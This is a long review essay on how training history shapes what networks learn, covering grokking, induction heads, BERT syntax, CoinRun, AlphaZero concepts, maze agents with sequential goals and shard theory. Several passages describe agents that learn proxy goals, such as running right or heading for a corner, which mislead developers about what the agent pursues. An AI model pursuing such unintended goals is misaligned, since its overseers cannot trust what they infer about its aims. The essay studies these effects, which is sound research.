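This equals 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14 but −0.99 with k = 35, so adding the two terms rules it out. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also built two *progress measures*, which track a mechanism's formation before it visibly affects behaviour. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation circuit forms. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed, so it rises as the network shifts from memory to rotation.

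| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network memorises in the first period and builds the rotation circuit in the second. In the third, it loses the memorised solution under *weight decay*, a constant pressure on the weights to shrink. Anyone who watched only the loss on new examples would have thought the circuit began forming about 8,000 epochs later than it did. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar did not grok.

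The method's weakness is that the researchers got the five frequencies from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that people usually derive progress measures this way, by analysing the completed mechanism and then going back to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can miss an algorithm that developed during training but later disappeared, and it may not transfer to another run. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

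Transformers don't always add in this way. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two known algorithms for the task, "Clock" and the less familiar "Pizza", and says that explaining in comparable detail how training leads to them is an open problem. There has been some progress in explaining why grokking happens. Barez and colleagues cite an account in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. This account correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

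### Dating a change that the average conceals

A smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes if they happen at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) introduces POLCA, a method for finding these changes without first specifying which abilities to look for.

POLCA divides the loss by example and also by the direction in which the weights move. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

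change = [b·∇L(x; θ_t)] × [b·(θ_t+1 − θ_t)] + a correction for curvature

The first bracket is the slope of the loss on x along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. A slope of −2 and a movement of 0.1 change the loss by −0.2. Adding up these changes produces a separate learning curve for each example in each direction. Examples with similar curves may depend on the same ability, so the researchers group them. They choose directions along which the loss has high curvature at successive checkpoints, and drop any along which the average loss went up.

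In the first experiment, a model with 9 million weights learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but no group had more than 51% carrying examples. With POLCA, one group had 97%. The main change came after the overall loss had flattened in 36% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

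The second model had 40 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia. The researchers kept 26 directions, and 22 of them had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as commas after a parenthetical phrase.

These results are promising, but several of the researchers' choices make tidy groups more likely. The 97% is for the best group, and a method that makes many groups is more likely to produce at least one pure group. For each direction, the researchers also removed every token whose loss increased along it, on average about half of the tokens. For the Wikipedia model, they decided on the final description of each group by reading the ten examples nearest its middle, which has the same risks as reading a neuron's top examples.

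There is a further problem with dating. Kangaslahti and colleagues use almost the same definition of an onset as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. For a measurement f, the onset is the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed interval. If an ability scores 50, 51, 52, 70 and 75 at steps 10,000 to 50,000, the onset is step 30,000, because growth speeds up there from 1 point to 18. But the formula gives a date for almost any curve, including one that rises gradually with some noise. A date is therefore not evidence that anything happened suddenly. Researchers also need to show that the jump is larger than the noise, and that it comes at a similar time in several runs.

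### Why timing is weak evidence of cause

The best-known example of a change whose timing in training is known comes from a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. As Kendiukhov recounts, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed at that point, and the models became much better at in-context learning, which here means using earlier text to predict later text. The benefit from earlier text, measured in nats of loss, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

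Later work makes this look less like a single event. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads of the future induction circuit began to connect before their behaviour changed. In the larger Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found that features for the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000, but most induction features formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (about 20 to 200 billion tokens), long after the change Olsson and colleagues described. The results are compatible, since the models differed and a general copying mechanism could form early while features for particular kinds of repetition accumulate later. But the date given for induction depends on what researchers measure.

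It is also hard to infer from the timing that induction heads caused the improvement. Two things can appear together because something else produced both. If the designer adds larger mazes at step 20,000, the maze agent may develop a dead-end detector and start taking shorter routes, even though neither depends on the other. Coincidences are also likely because networks contain so many features. The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained had 98,304 features. If only 1% of them formed at the same time as some ability, 983 features would be candidates for its cause, and around step 1,000 far more would be.

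If a structure appears before an ability, that is only weak evidence that the structure causes the ability, because it may seem to appear first just because the test for it is more sensitive. Wang and Murfet came closer to a causal test by giving certain tokens no weight in training, which prevented induction heads from forming. Their experiment shows that the data affects the heads, but the same change in data could affect in-context learning in other ways. To test whether a structure causes an ability, researchers need to change the structure while keeping the data the same.

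### Changing when syntax forms

Chen and colleagues did this with BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model, in the grammar study that Saphra used as an example. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In a sentence about birds that build ugly nests, one head may attend from "nests" to "ugly", while another attends from "nests" to "build". They call this *syntactic attention structure*. To measure it at each checkpoint, they used the heads' attention to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, then compared the predictions with the correct analysis. They tested BERT's grammar separately with pairs of sentences, only one of which was acceptable, so random guessing would score 50%.

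In all three ordinary runs, the structure appeared in a brief window, and the grammar score began to rise soon afterwards. The jumps also appeared with continuous measures. But across seeds, models with more of the structure were not better at language tasks, which gave a reason to doubt that it mattered.

The researchers therefore added a term to the loss:

total loss = fill-in-the-blank loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

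A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it, while the training text stays the same. These are the averages over three runs at step 100,000:

| Training | Fill-in-the-blank loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

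When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, the sudden rise in grammatical ability didn't happen. They conclude that a model needs the structure to learn complex grammar.

General damage to the model doesn't explain the fall in its grammar score to 67% very well. The penalty could have done some damage, since it discourages attention to words that may be useful for other reasons, and the fill-in-the-blank loss did get worse. But the loss worsened much more when the researchers promoted the structure, and those models kept their grammar score of 74%. A control that penalised attention between nearby words with no grammatical link would better separate general damage from the effect of suppressing the structure.

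Calling the structure "necessary" may still be too strong. A score of 67% is well above chance, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the abilities. The difference between 74% and 67% is also only about 1.9 times its standard error, with three runs each. Having more of the structure doesn't seem to be enough to improve grammar, since promoting it brought no improvement by step 100,000.

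The timing of the penalty also mattered. Suppressing the structure for the first 3,000 steps made it form sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. The model also filled in blanks slightly better, though this advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty lasted too long, the structure never appeared suddenly. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another useful strategy, which emerges at around step 6,000 when the structure is suppressed. Models performed worst when the penalty ended while that other strategy was forming.

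This weakens the hope that a simple early curriculum will produce an interpretable model. The interpretable structure competed with something else that helped the model, and favouring that structure throughout training made predictions much worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that simple early data could have a similar effect by encouraging simplistic strategies that help at first but do harm later.

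### What the final checkpoint would have missed

The syntax experiment is the clearest case of a finding that the final weights could not have provided. Comparing the finished models revealed no link between more structure and better grammar. Switching off the grammatical heads in one of them would have shown only whether that model could perform well without them, not whether the heads were necessary for learning.

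In the grokking study, a rotation algorithm grew inside the network for 8,000 epochs while performance on new examples stayed poor. The final network contains the algorithm but no obvious record of that growth. Developers who monitor training runs need to know that this can happen. However, the study better supports sceptics who doubt that training history helps in interpreting a finished network, because Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the final weights and then used it to make sense of the checkpoints.

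Two results suggest that training history can also help interpret the finished model. POLCA identified carrying from learning curves without anyone specifying it in advance. Someone who already suspected that carrying mattered could have tested the final model for it, so the learning curves helped by suggesting what to look for. Ge and colleagues also found that, for the number of features it used, their crosscoder reconstructed the final checkpoint's activations slightly more accurately than a sparse autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone. But the crosscoder used activations from 32 checkpoints, and more accurate reconstruction doesn't necessarily help anyone predict what the model will do.

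None of these studies compared analysts who had the checkpoints with analysts who had only the final weights, so the evidence that watching training helps is much stronger for understanding how networks learn than for predicting what finished networks will do. Checkpoints would probably help with both in the case of the maze agent's late switch from diamonds to red. If the agent follows diamonds at checkpoint 120 and red at checkpoint 121, the designer has two nearly identical networks that behave differently in the same test maze. The designer could then locate the change by copying activations or weights from one network into the other, without fully explaining either.

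## Learned goals and concepts in reinforcement learning agents

Comparing checkpoints 120 and 121 could show where the maze agent switched from diamonds to red, but not why training caused the switch. The reason is harder to find for an agent than for a language model in pretraining, because an agent's behaviour partly determines the data it learns from next.

An agent learns from *trajectories*, each a record of what it observed, did and earned in one episode. Training tries to raise the expected return,

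R(w) = Σ q_w(τ)·r(τ)

where r(τ) is the reward from trajectory τ, and q_w(τ) is the probability that an agent with weights w produces it. Every update to w also changes q_w, and so changes the mixture of episodes behind the next update. If the maze agent already tends to turn towards red things, it will collect many episodes about red things and few about black diamonds.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports an extreme case of orderly training. The researchers trained agents on video games with a fixed sequence of levels. Finishing a level took the agent to the next one, and any failure ended the episode, so an agent met the later levels only once it was good at the earlier ones. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level. Most became competent at the first several, but they had mostly learned those particular levels,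 and almost nothing carried over when the researchers tested them on levels chosen at random.

Researchers studying an agent want to know what it pursues as well as what it represents, because it may represent both red and diamonds but pursue only one of them.

### Varied levels and readable features

The most direct evidence that experience affects an agent's interpretability comes from CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play it for about 2 billion steps. The network receives one frame at a time and outputs a probability for each action and a *value*, which estimates how likely the agent is to finish the level (with a small discount for delay).

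To find out what the value depended on, they used *attribution*, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. If a layer has activations a, and the rest of the network turns them into the value F(a), then the share of activation i is

share_i = a_i × (average of ∂F/∂a_i as all the activations rise together from 0 to a)

and the shares add up to F(a) − F(0). Grouping the shares gave features that people could name, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value, and saws usually lowered it.

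The researchers tested the saw feature by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received it. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible to the original network, saws caused failures in 32.20% of levels. The edit produced only about 39% as many extra failures as hiding the saws did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

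Nearly all the readable features were in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which process images. This layer locates objects, and the level generator varies how those objects are arranged. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised small configurations of colour. It also has only a few rules, and the later layers contained mixtures that were hard to decipher. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the *diversity hypothesis*: readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data is varied enough at that level. They reason that a network can memorise data with little variety, so training does not favour general features.

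They tested this by varying the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. They trained two networks for each number, and two researchers separately rated eight features from each network. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value made sense, so a feature for background scenery scored badly. The averages below combine the two networks and, for the ratings, the two researchers.

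| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is large, but the ratings are rough. For one of the networks with 100 training levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. They didn't know the number of levels, but could sometimes guess it, because a network that has memorised its levels produces a suspiciously smooth value. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

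All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, yet they differed greatly on new ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety on readability from its effect on generalisation. The researchers think variety makes features readable by improving generalisation, in which case the two effects would be hard to separate anyway. They also tried to extend the result by retraining the network with randomly generated images for the game's objects, but gradient-based pictures of its features did not become noticeably clearer. They suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

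Later projects have used similar agents without testing the hypothesis. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a small network, modelled on the one from CoinRun, that learned a game called Heist only when it had an unlimited supply of generated levels. A larger network could learn from a limited set. The variety of levels can therefore determine whether a small network learns a game at all, but this result doesn't show whether variety makes the network easier to interpret. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of CoinRun agent, but they all trained on 10 levels.

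The CoinRun result supports the part of the shaping claim about the content of experience. The levels came in no particular order, and the networks people found easiest to interpret had the most varied experience from the start. This is some evidence against the idea that a designer should introduce one thing at a time.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so all its training data came from its own behaviour. Its opponent improved as it did, so the games got harder without anyone designing a curriculum.

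In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues used probes to reconstruct human chess concepts from the network's activations at every layer and across training. This shows when information about a concept becomes available and how deep in the network it is. They could reconstruct many human concepts reliably, though the reconstructions tended to be incomplete. AlphaZero therefore encodes some information about a position that the probed concepts don't capture.

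They also related AlphaZero's judgement of a position to these concepts, roughly as a weighted sum:

value ≈ c₁ × (concept 1) + c₂ × (concept 2) + …

Refitting the weights at each checkpoint shows how a concept's importance changes. For example, if the weight on material (the pieces each side has left) rises from 0.1 to 0.6, AlphaZero's evaluation has come to depend much more on material. This shows a little more than a probe does, but it is still a correlation, since concepts that people can name may be correlated with others they can't.

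*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) compares when AlphaZero represents a concept with when it can use it. The game was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One concept was the *bridge*, a pair of stones that the opponent can't separate with a single move. Probes tested whether the network's activations contained each concept, and board positions designed for the purpose tested whether AlphaZero could use the concept to win.

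Probes recovered short-term concepts slightly better than long-term ones. AlphaZero's results on the designed positions improved about halfway through training. For the bridge, AlphaZero's activations contained related information earlier, but it could not act on that information until about 60% of the way through training, so a researcher using only the probe would have dated the concept too early.

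The date also depends on which part of AlphaZero the researcher tests. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations, and this combination began to pass the tests before the network's own move preferences did. Even at the end of training, in 25% of the tests for useless moves, AlphaZero made moves that could not affect the game. Wasted moves may do little harm when AlphaZero is winning anyway, so training may put little pressure on it to learn a concept that a person would find obvious.

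Training history has also helped researchers find concepts that people did not already have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex chess positions, then searched its activations for directions that might represent new concepts. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it and it seemed to be missing from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts. The history helped people learn from a finished agent, but the study doesn't show how much the researchers would have found without it.

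These results don't test whether an agent's training history affects how easily its concepts can be found. AlphaZero's self-play was a single curriculum, and the researchers did not train a second AlphaZero on differently ordered games for comparison.

### Maze agents with two goals in turn

Brown and Young controlled the order in which their maze agents learned goals. Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid with one goal object. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

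The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (crosses, diamonds, plusses and rings). Twelve agents each learned to reach one of these objects. The researchers then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second goal, either red or black. This gave 96 agents with two goals, each trained for 3 million steps per goal. In further runs they put a second, worthless object in the training mazes, which brought the total to 298 agents.

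To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, the researchers put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added the colour green and two new shapes, so there were 4 × 6 = 24 possible objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Those 276 results are easier to understand if the agent behaves as though every object has a score. The rule is

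P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a red diamond scores 2.0 and a black cross 0.5, an agent that reaches one of them should choose the diamond with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. The agent may also run out of time before reaching either object. The model counts this as a third option with a score of 0, so the full prediction is about 74% for the diamond, 16% for the cross and 10% for neither.

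The rule could easily have failed, because it constrains how an agent's choices relate to each other. If the agent prefers A to B by 1.5 and B to C by 1, the rule requires it to choose A over C about 92% of the time. Training didn't require this, as the agents never had to choose between two rewarding objects. Brown and Young fitted the 24 scores for each agent using three-quarters of the 276 pairs, then predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they got the direction of the preference right 89.73% of the time, so the 24 scores summarise most of what these agents do across all the pairs.

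Based on the scores, the agents' preferences reflected more than the last goal they had trained on. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds, and later red crosses, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Agents whose goals had covered more colours and shapes also went after more kinds of object.

When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first could interfere with learning the second. An agent trained only on red crosses came to value crosses much more than red. An agent trained on red diamonds first had a stronger preference for red and learned to value crosses only weakly. Going to red things already earned most of the reward in the second stage, so training did little to teach the agent about shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. Reversing the order of two such goals often changed the agent's preferences considerably. When the goals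 had nothing in common, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

The properties of the mazes mattered too. Black was also the colour of the walls, and agents with black goals mostly generalised by shape.

### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's scores from only a description of its training. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates the training of a very small imaginary agent instead of the real network, which has 4.8 million weights.

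The method describes an object as a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape. The value of the object is

v = φ · Sw

where w is a list of ten numbers that change during the simulated training. The table S stays fixed. It determines how quickly each colour and shape gains value, and how training on one affects the others. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−v), and training raises

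J = p + τ·h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The h term is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Following the gradient,

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

moves w until v reaches 1/τ, where the first factor is zero. If training continues for long enough, the result of a stage is

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ

Each new stage starts where the previous one ended, with a new φ. The researchers fitted 57 numbers (S, τ and the starting value of w) to the choices of real agents and used the same numbers for every agent. The fitted τ was 0.698, so v settles at about 1.43 and p at about 81%.

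A simplified example shows how this produces blocking. Suppose that colours and shapes don't affect each other, and that all values start at zero. Each stage then divides the gap between the goal's current value and 1.43 between its colour and its shape, in proportion to how quickly each gains value. In the fitted model, these rates are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses, which gives:

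| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

In the second row, red is already worth 0.81 after the first stage, so the gap in the second stage is only 0.63, and crosses get part of that. The last two agents trained on the same two goals for the same time, but the rule predicts that they will have different preferences in a maze with a black cross and a black diamond. The first agent should slightly prefer the diamond (55% to 45%) and the second agent should prefer the cross (63% to 37%), excluding episodes in which they reach neither.

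The full model predicts the real agents' behaviour fairly well. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions, scoring each by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower scores are better. The first two columns of results are for agents they had not used in fitting.

| Version of the model | Loss on new training sequences | Loss on two-goal agents, fitted only to one-goal agents | Correct direction, on the data used for fitting |
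|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

When Brown and Young left out the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the full model got the direction right 79.0% of the time.

The second row of results matters most for the shaping claim. On new training sequences, using all of an agent's goals without their order gives about 96% of the full model's improvement over using only the last goal. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture this effect fully. Order matters mainly for goals that share a colour or shape, and many of the sequences had no such goals. It also made more difference when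 the model was trained only on one-goal agents and had to predict the effect of combining goals.

The experiment is limited because it used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. The model also assumes that an agent values an object's colour and shape separately and adds the two values. An agent that valued red diamonds, but not other red objects or other diamonds, would not fit the model.

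### What the wider agenda assumes

The maze experiment is the first test of a wider agenda called *developmental cognitive interpretability*. "Cognitive" here means explaining an agent in terms of goals, beliefs and motives that sit between its behaviour and its weights. A researcher would judge such an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour in new situations, without needing to find a matching feature or circuit in the network. The agenda makes four assumptions:

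1. An agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure.
2. A small number of understandable quantities, such as scores, can capture that structure.
3. Information about training is enough to predict how those quantities change, without any data from the trained agent itself.
4. What researchers learn from similar agents carries over to new training sequences and new situations.

The maze agents provide some support for all four. Language models provide evidence for the first two, since models of choice similar to the one above can describe many of their preferences, though their behaviour can also depend heavily on small details of the situation. The third and fourth have not been tested directly in language models, as the agenda's proponents acknowledge. These two matter most to the maze agent's designer, who would like to know what a curriculum will produce before training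 an agent on it.

### When a simple strategy comes first

An agent's goal can also change within a single stage of training, while the rewards and the mixture of mazes stay the same. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used singular learning theory to explain why. In place of the loss they use *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

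G(w) = R_max − R(w)

They extended the theory's trade-off between accuracy and complexity (measured by λ) to regret, with trajectories in place of training samples. A simple strategy with high regret can therefore be the most probable until a more complex one with lower regret overtakes it.

The theory was difficult to extend because an agent's data comes from earlier versions of itself. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by weighting each trajectory by the probability that the current agent would produce it, divided by the probability for the version that did. If an old version took a certain route 20% of the time and the current one would take it 60% of the time, that trajectory counts three times. Calculating the weight doesn't require knowing how the environment works, because the environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities and it cancels out. Their proof needs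 an assumption that holds, for example, when the environment is deterministic after an episode starts.

They tested the idea with a mouse in an empty 11 × 11 grid. The mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, and earned more for getting there sooner. In about 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and otherwise it could be anywhere. Typical agents went through three strategies, and the researchers estimated λ for each in 25 training runs:

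| Strategy | Average estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Each change of strategy came with a sharp drop in regret and a sharp rise in λ, as the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because most runs with them showed both changes. Under some other settings, agents skipped the second strategy. The theory's link to gradient descent is still unproven, as it is for language models.

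The second strategy is a small example of the red diamond problem. An agent that heads for the corner collects the cheese in many episodes, and a developer who stopped training then might think it wanted cheese. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, agents never learn to look for it elsewhere. In this experiment, the mixture of episodes determined whether the agent got past the misleading strategy, and the agent went through its stages while the mixture stayed the same.

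Late in the third stage, λ slowly fell while the mouse kept behaving the same way, so the network was changing how it carried out the strategy. Elliott and colleagues suggest measuring λ for individual layers to find out what is happening inside the network, but they have not yet done this for an agent.

They conclude from their results that an agent's later strategy can be a different algorithm that replaces the earlier one, in contrast to the common view that later strategies refine and add to earlier ones. Brown and Young's results seem to conflict with that conclusion, since their agents kept their old preferences through a second stage of training. The results probably differ because Brown and Young's agents lost very little reward by keeping an old preference. An agent that has learned to like blue diamonds loses no reward in mazes that contain only red crosses, whereas a mouse that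 always heads for the corner keeps losing reward because it misses the cheese in many episodes.

### Do early experiences fix an agent's values?

As of late 2022, *shard theory*, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, made the much stronger claim that the values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the path of its training and relatively little on its architecture. It also held that developers could in principle produce the values they want by choosing which situations an agent meets and when to reward it. The theory describes an agent's values as a collection of *shards*, which are influences on its decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that are active only in some situations. A baby might acquire one shard from enjoying juice, which makes it reach for a bottle it can see, and another for playing with adults.

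The main argument for path dependence is that an agent with values selects its own later experience. A person who cares about staying healthy may avoid the sweet shop, so their liking for sweets gets no further reinforcement. In an extreme case, even a very simple learner can limit its own experience this way. Suppose an agent expects a return of −1 from each of two corridors and always takes the one with the higher expected return. It tries the left corridor first and gets 0.2. From then on it expects more from the left corridor, so it never discovers that the right one returns 1.

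Critics accept that this can happen but doubt that it is typical of capable agents. Developers can make agents explore more, or start them off by imitating people. If an agent trains on many different tasks, a value that doesn't quite match the reward will reduce its reward on some of them, so training should tend to remove that value. This argument resembles the explanation suggested above for the mouse and the maze agents.

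Critics of shard theory also doubt that developers could control which values an agent learns. Small transformers trained on modular addition settle on different sets of frequencies depending on the random seed, even when every training step uses all the data. Since their training experience is identical, the difference can only come from their starting weights. If an agent's values varied in the same way, designers couldn't control them, even though they would depend on the agent's history. The transformers use three to five frequencies, while other kinds of network use as many as 50 for the same task, which counts against the claim that architecture matters little. Shard theory also lacks a precise definition of a shard, so researchers can't yet check whether a network contains one.

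Brown and Young's results support a modest version of the theory. Early values persisted and affected later learning in partly predictable ways. But the choice of goals mattered much more than their order. The rates at which colours and shapes gained value probably also depend on the architecture, since networks of this type are known to favour shape.

### Easier to read, or only easier to predict?

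The CoinRun study is the only one of these experiments that compared how readable agents were after different training, and it varied the number of levels, not their order. Even in that study, readable features might not have revealed the agent's goal. In other CoinRun experiments, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to run to the right, and still did so when the coin was elsewhere. Such an agent could well have a clear coin feature that raises its value estimate, because seeing a coin usually means the end of the level is near. An analyst who found that feature would have good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the agent's goal is to get the coin. Attribution to the action probabilities would be a better guide than attribution to the value, but only if the analyst also had levels with the coin in an unusual place.

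The maze agents became more predictable but no easier to interpret. Latent policy gradients predict what an agent will choose from the list of goals it trained on, without anyone examining the network. That may be enough for many practical purposes, but the designer can't tell from a high score for red whether the agent detects red as a person would or relies on one of its colour channels. The mouse's strategies were easy to describe because the grid has only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could examine what the agent does in every one.

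Tools for interpreting agents are also less developed than those for language models. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied sparse autoencoders to an agent trained on a simple task. The autoencoders produced some features that people could interpret but also many "dead" ones that never activated, so the number of interpretable features may depend as much on the autoencoder as on the agent.

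Brown and Young's design would suit a blind test of the shaping claim, because it includes pairs of agents that trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. Latent policy gradients correctly predict most of an agent's choices from the training sequence alone, so analysts who studied only the weights would need to predict those choices more accurately.

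## Do these claims hold for large language models?

Brown and Young could give hundreds of maze agents different histories because the agents were small and learned only one kind of goal. A large language model learns a huge number of skills at once from shuffled text, and few groups can afford to train even one. Most evidence about such models comes from public checkpoints, a handful of expensive experiments, and what developers publish about their own models.

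### The order in which models learn skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues found in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) that language models learn simple skills in a broadly similar order, even when their training data differs. They were testing the *implicit curriculum hypothesis*, which is that models learn skills in a consistent order during pretraining, with combined skills coming after their parts.

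The researchers used 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten public models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, and counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

To compare two models, they ranked the tasks by when each model learned them. If d_i is the difference between the two ranks of task i, and there are n tasks without ties, the rank correlation is

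ρ = 1 − 6·Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

If two models learn five tasks in the same order except for one swapped neighbouring pair, their ρ is 0.9. Across the 45 pairs of models, ρ averaged 0.81, and the lowest value was 0.64. Amber, which learned mostly from ordinary language, and Crystal, which learned from much more code, had a ρ of 0.87. All the models learned copying and simple questions about pronouns early. They usually learned to switch between capital and small letters next, then word endings, then translation, and finally harder or combined tasks.

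The agreement depends on what counts as learning a task. When the researchers used a fixed fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and one pair of models scored only 0.08. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of its low best score early while still doing the task badly. This explanation is reasonable, but the fixed threshold is biased too. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last, so two models that failed at the same hard tasks counted as agreeing about them.

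Models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases they learned it before one of its parts, and in three before both. The 54 include ties, which are likely when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. Some of the order also follows from the tasks, since a model that turns "hello" into "BONJOUR" must already have some way of finding the French word.

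A stable order is mixed evidence for the shaping claim. It suggests that shuffled text already takes a model through something like a staged curriculum, which leaves less for a designer to add. But Liu and colleagues studied models that other people had trained, so they couldn't test the effect of deliberately changing the order of the data.

### Predicting a learning curve from the inside

Liu and colleagues also found that a model represents tasks with similar learning curves in similar ways. They summarised each task as a *function vector*, an average of the model's activations at the point where it begins its answer, using only prompts that it answers correctly. They then left out one combined task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each training step t from the other tasks:

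predicted accuracy at t = Σ_j K(v, v_j)·α_j(t)

Here v is the vector for the missing task and v_j is the vector for task j. K is near 1 when two vectors are close and near 0 when they are far apart. α_j(t) comes from fitting the known curves. The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

R² here is a squared correlation, so it can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. Because most accuracy curves rise during training, a high R² is less impressive than it sounds. For the smallest model, predictions based only on simple tasks had an R² of 0.72 but were wrong by 30 percentage points on average. The method also needs correct answers to the missing task, so it can only help reconstruct how a known skill developed, not forecast one that the model hasn't yet learned.

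### What reading about AI does to a model

The best evidence that pretraining content affects a model's later dispositions comes from work on text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

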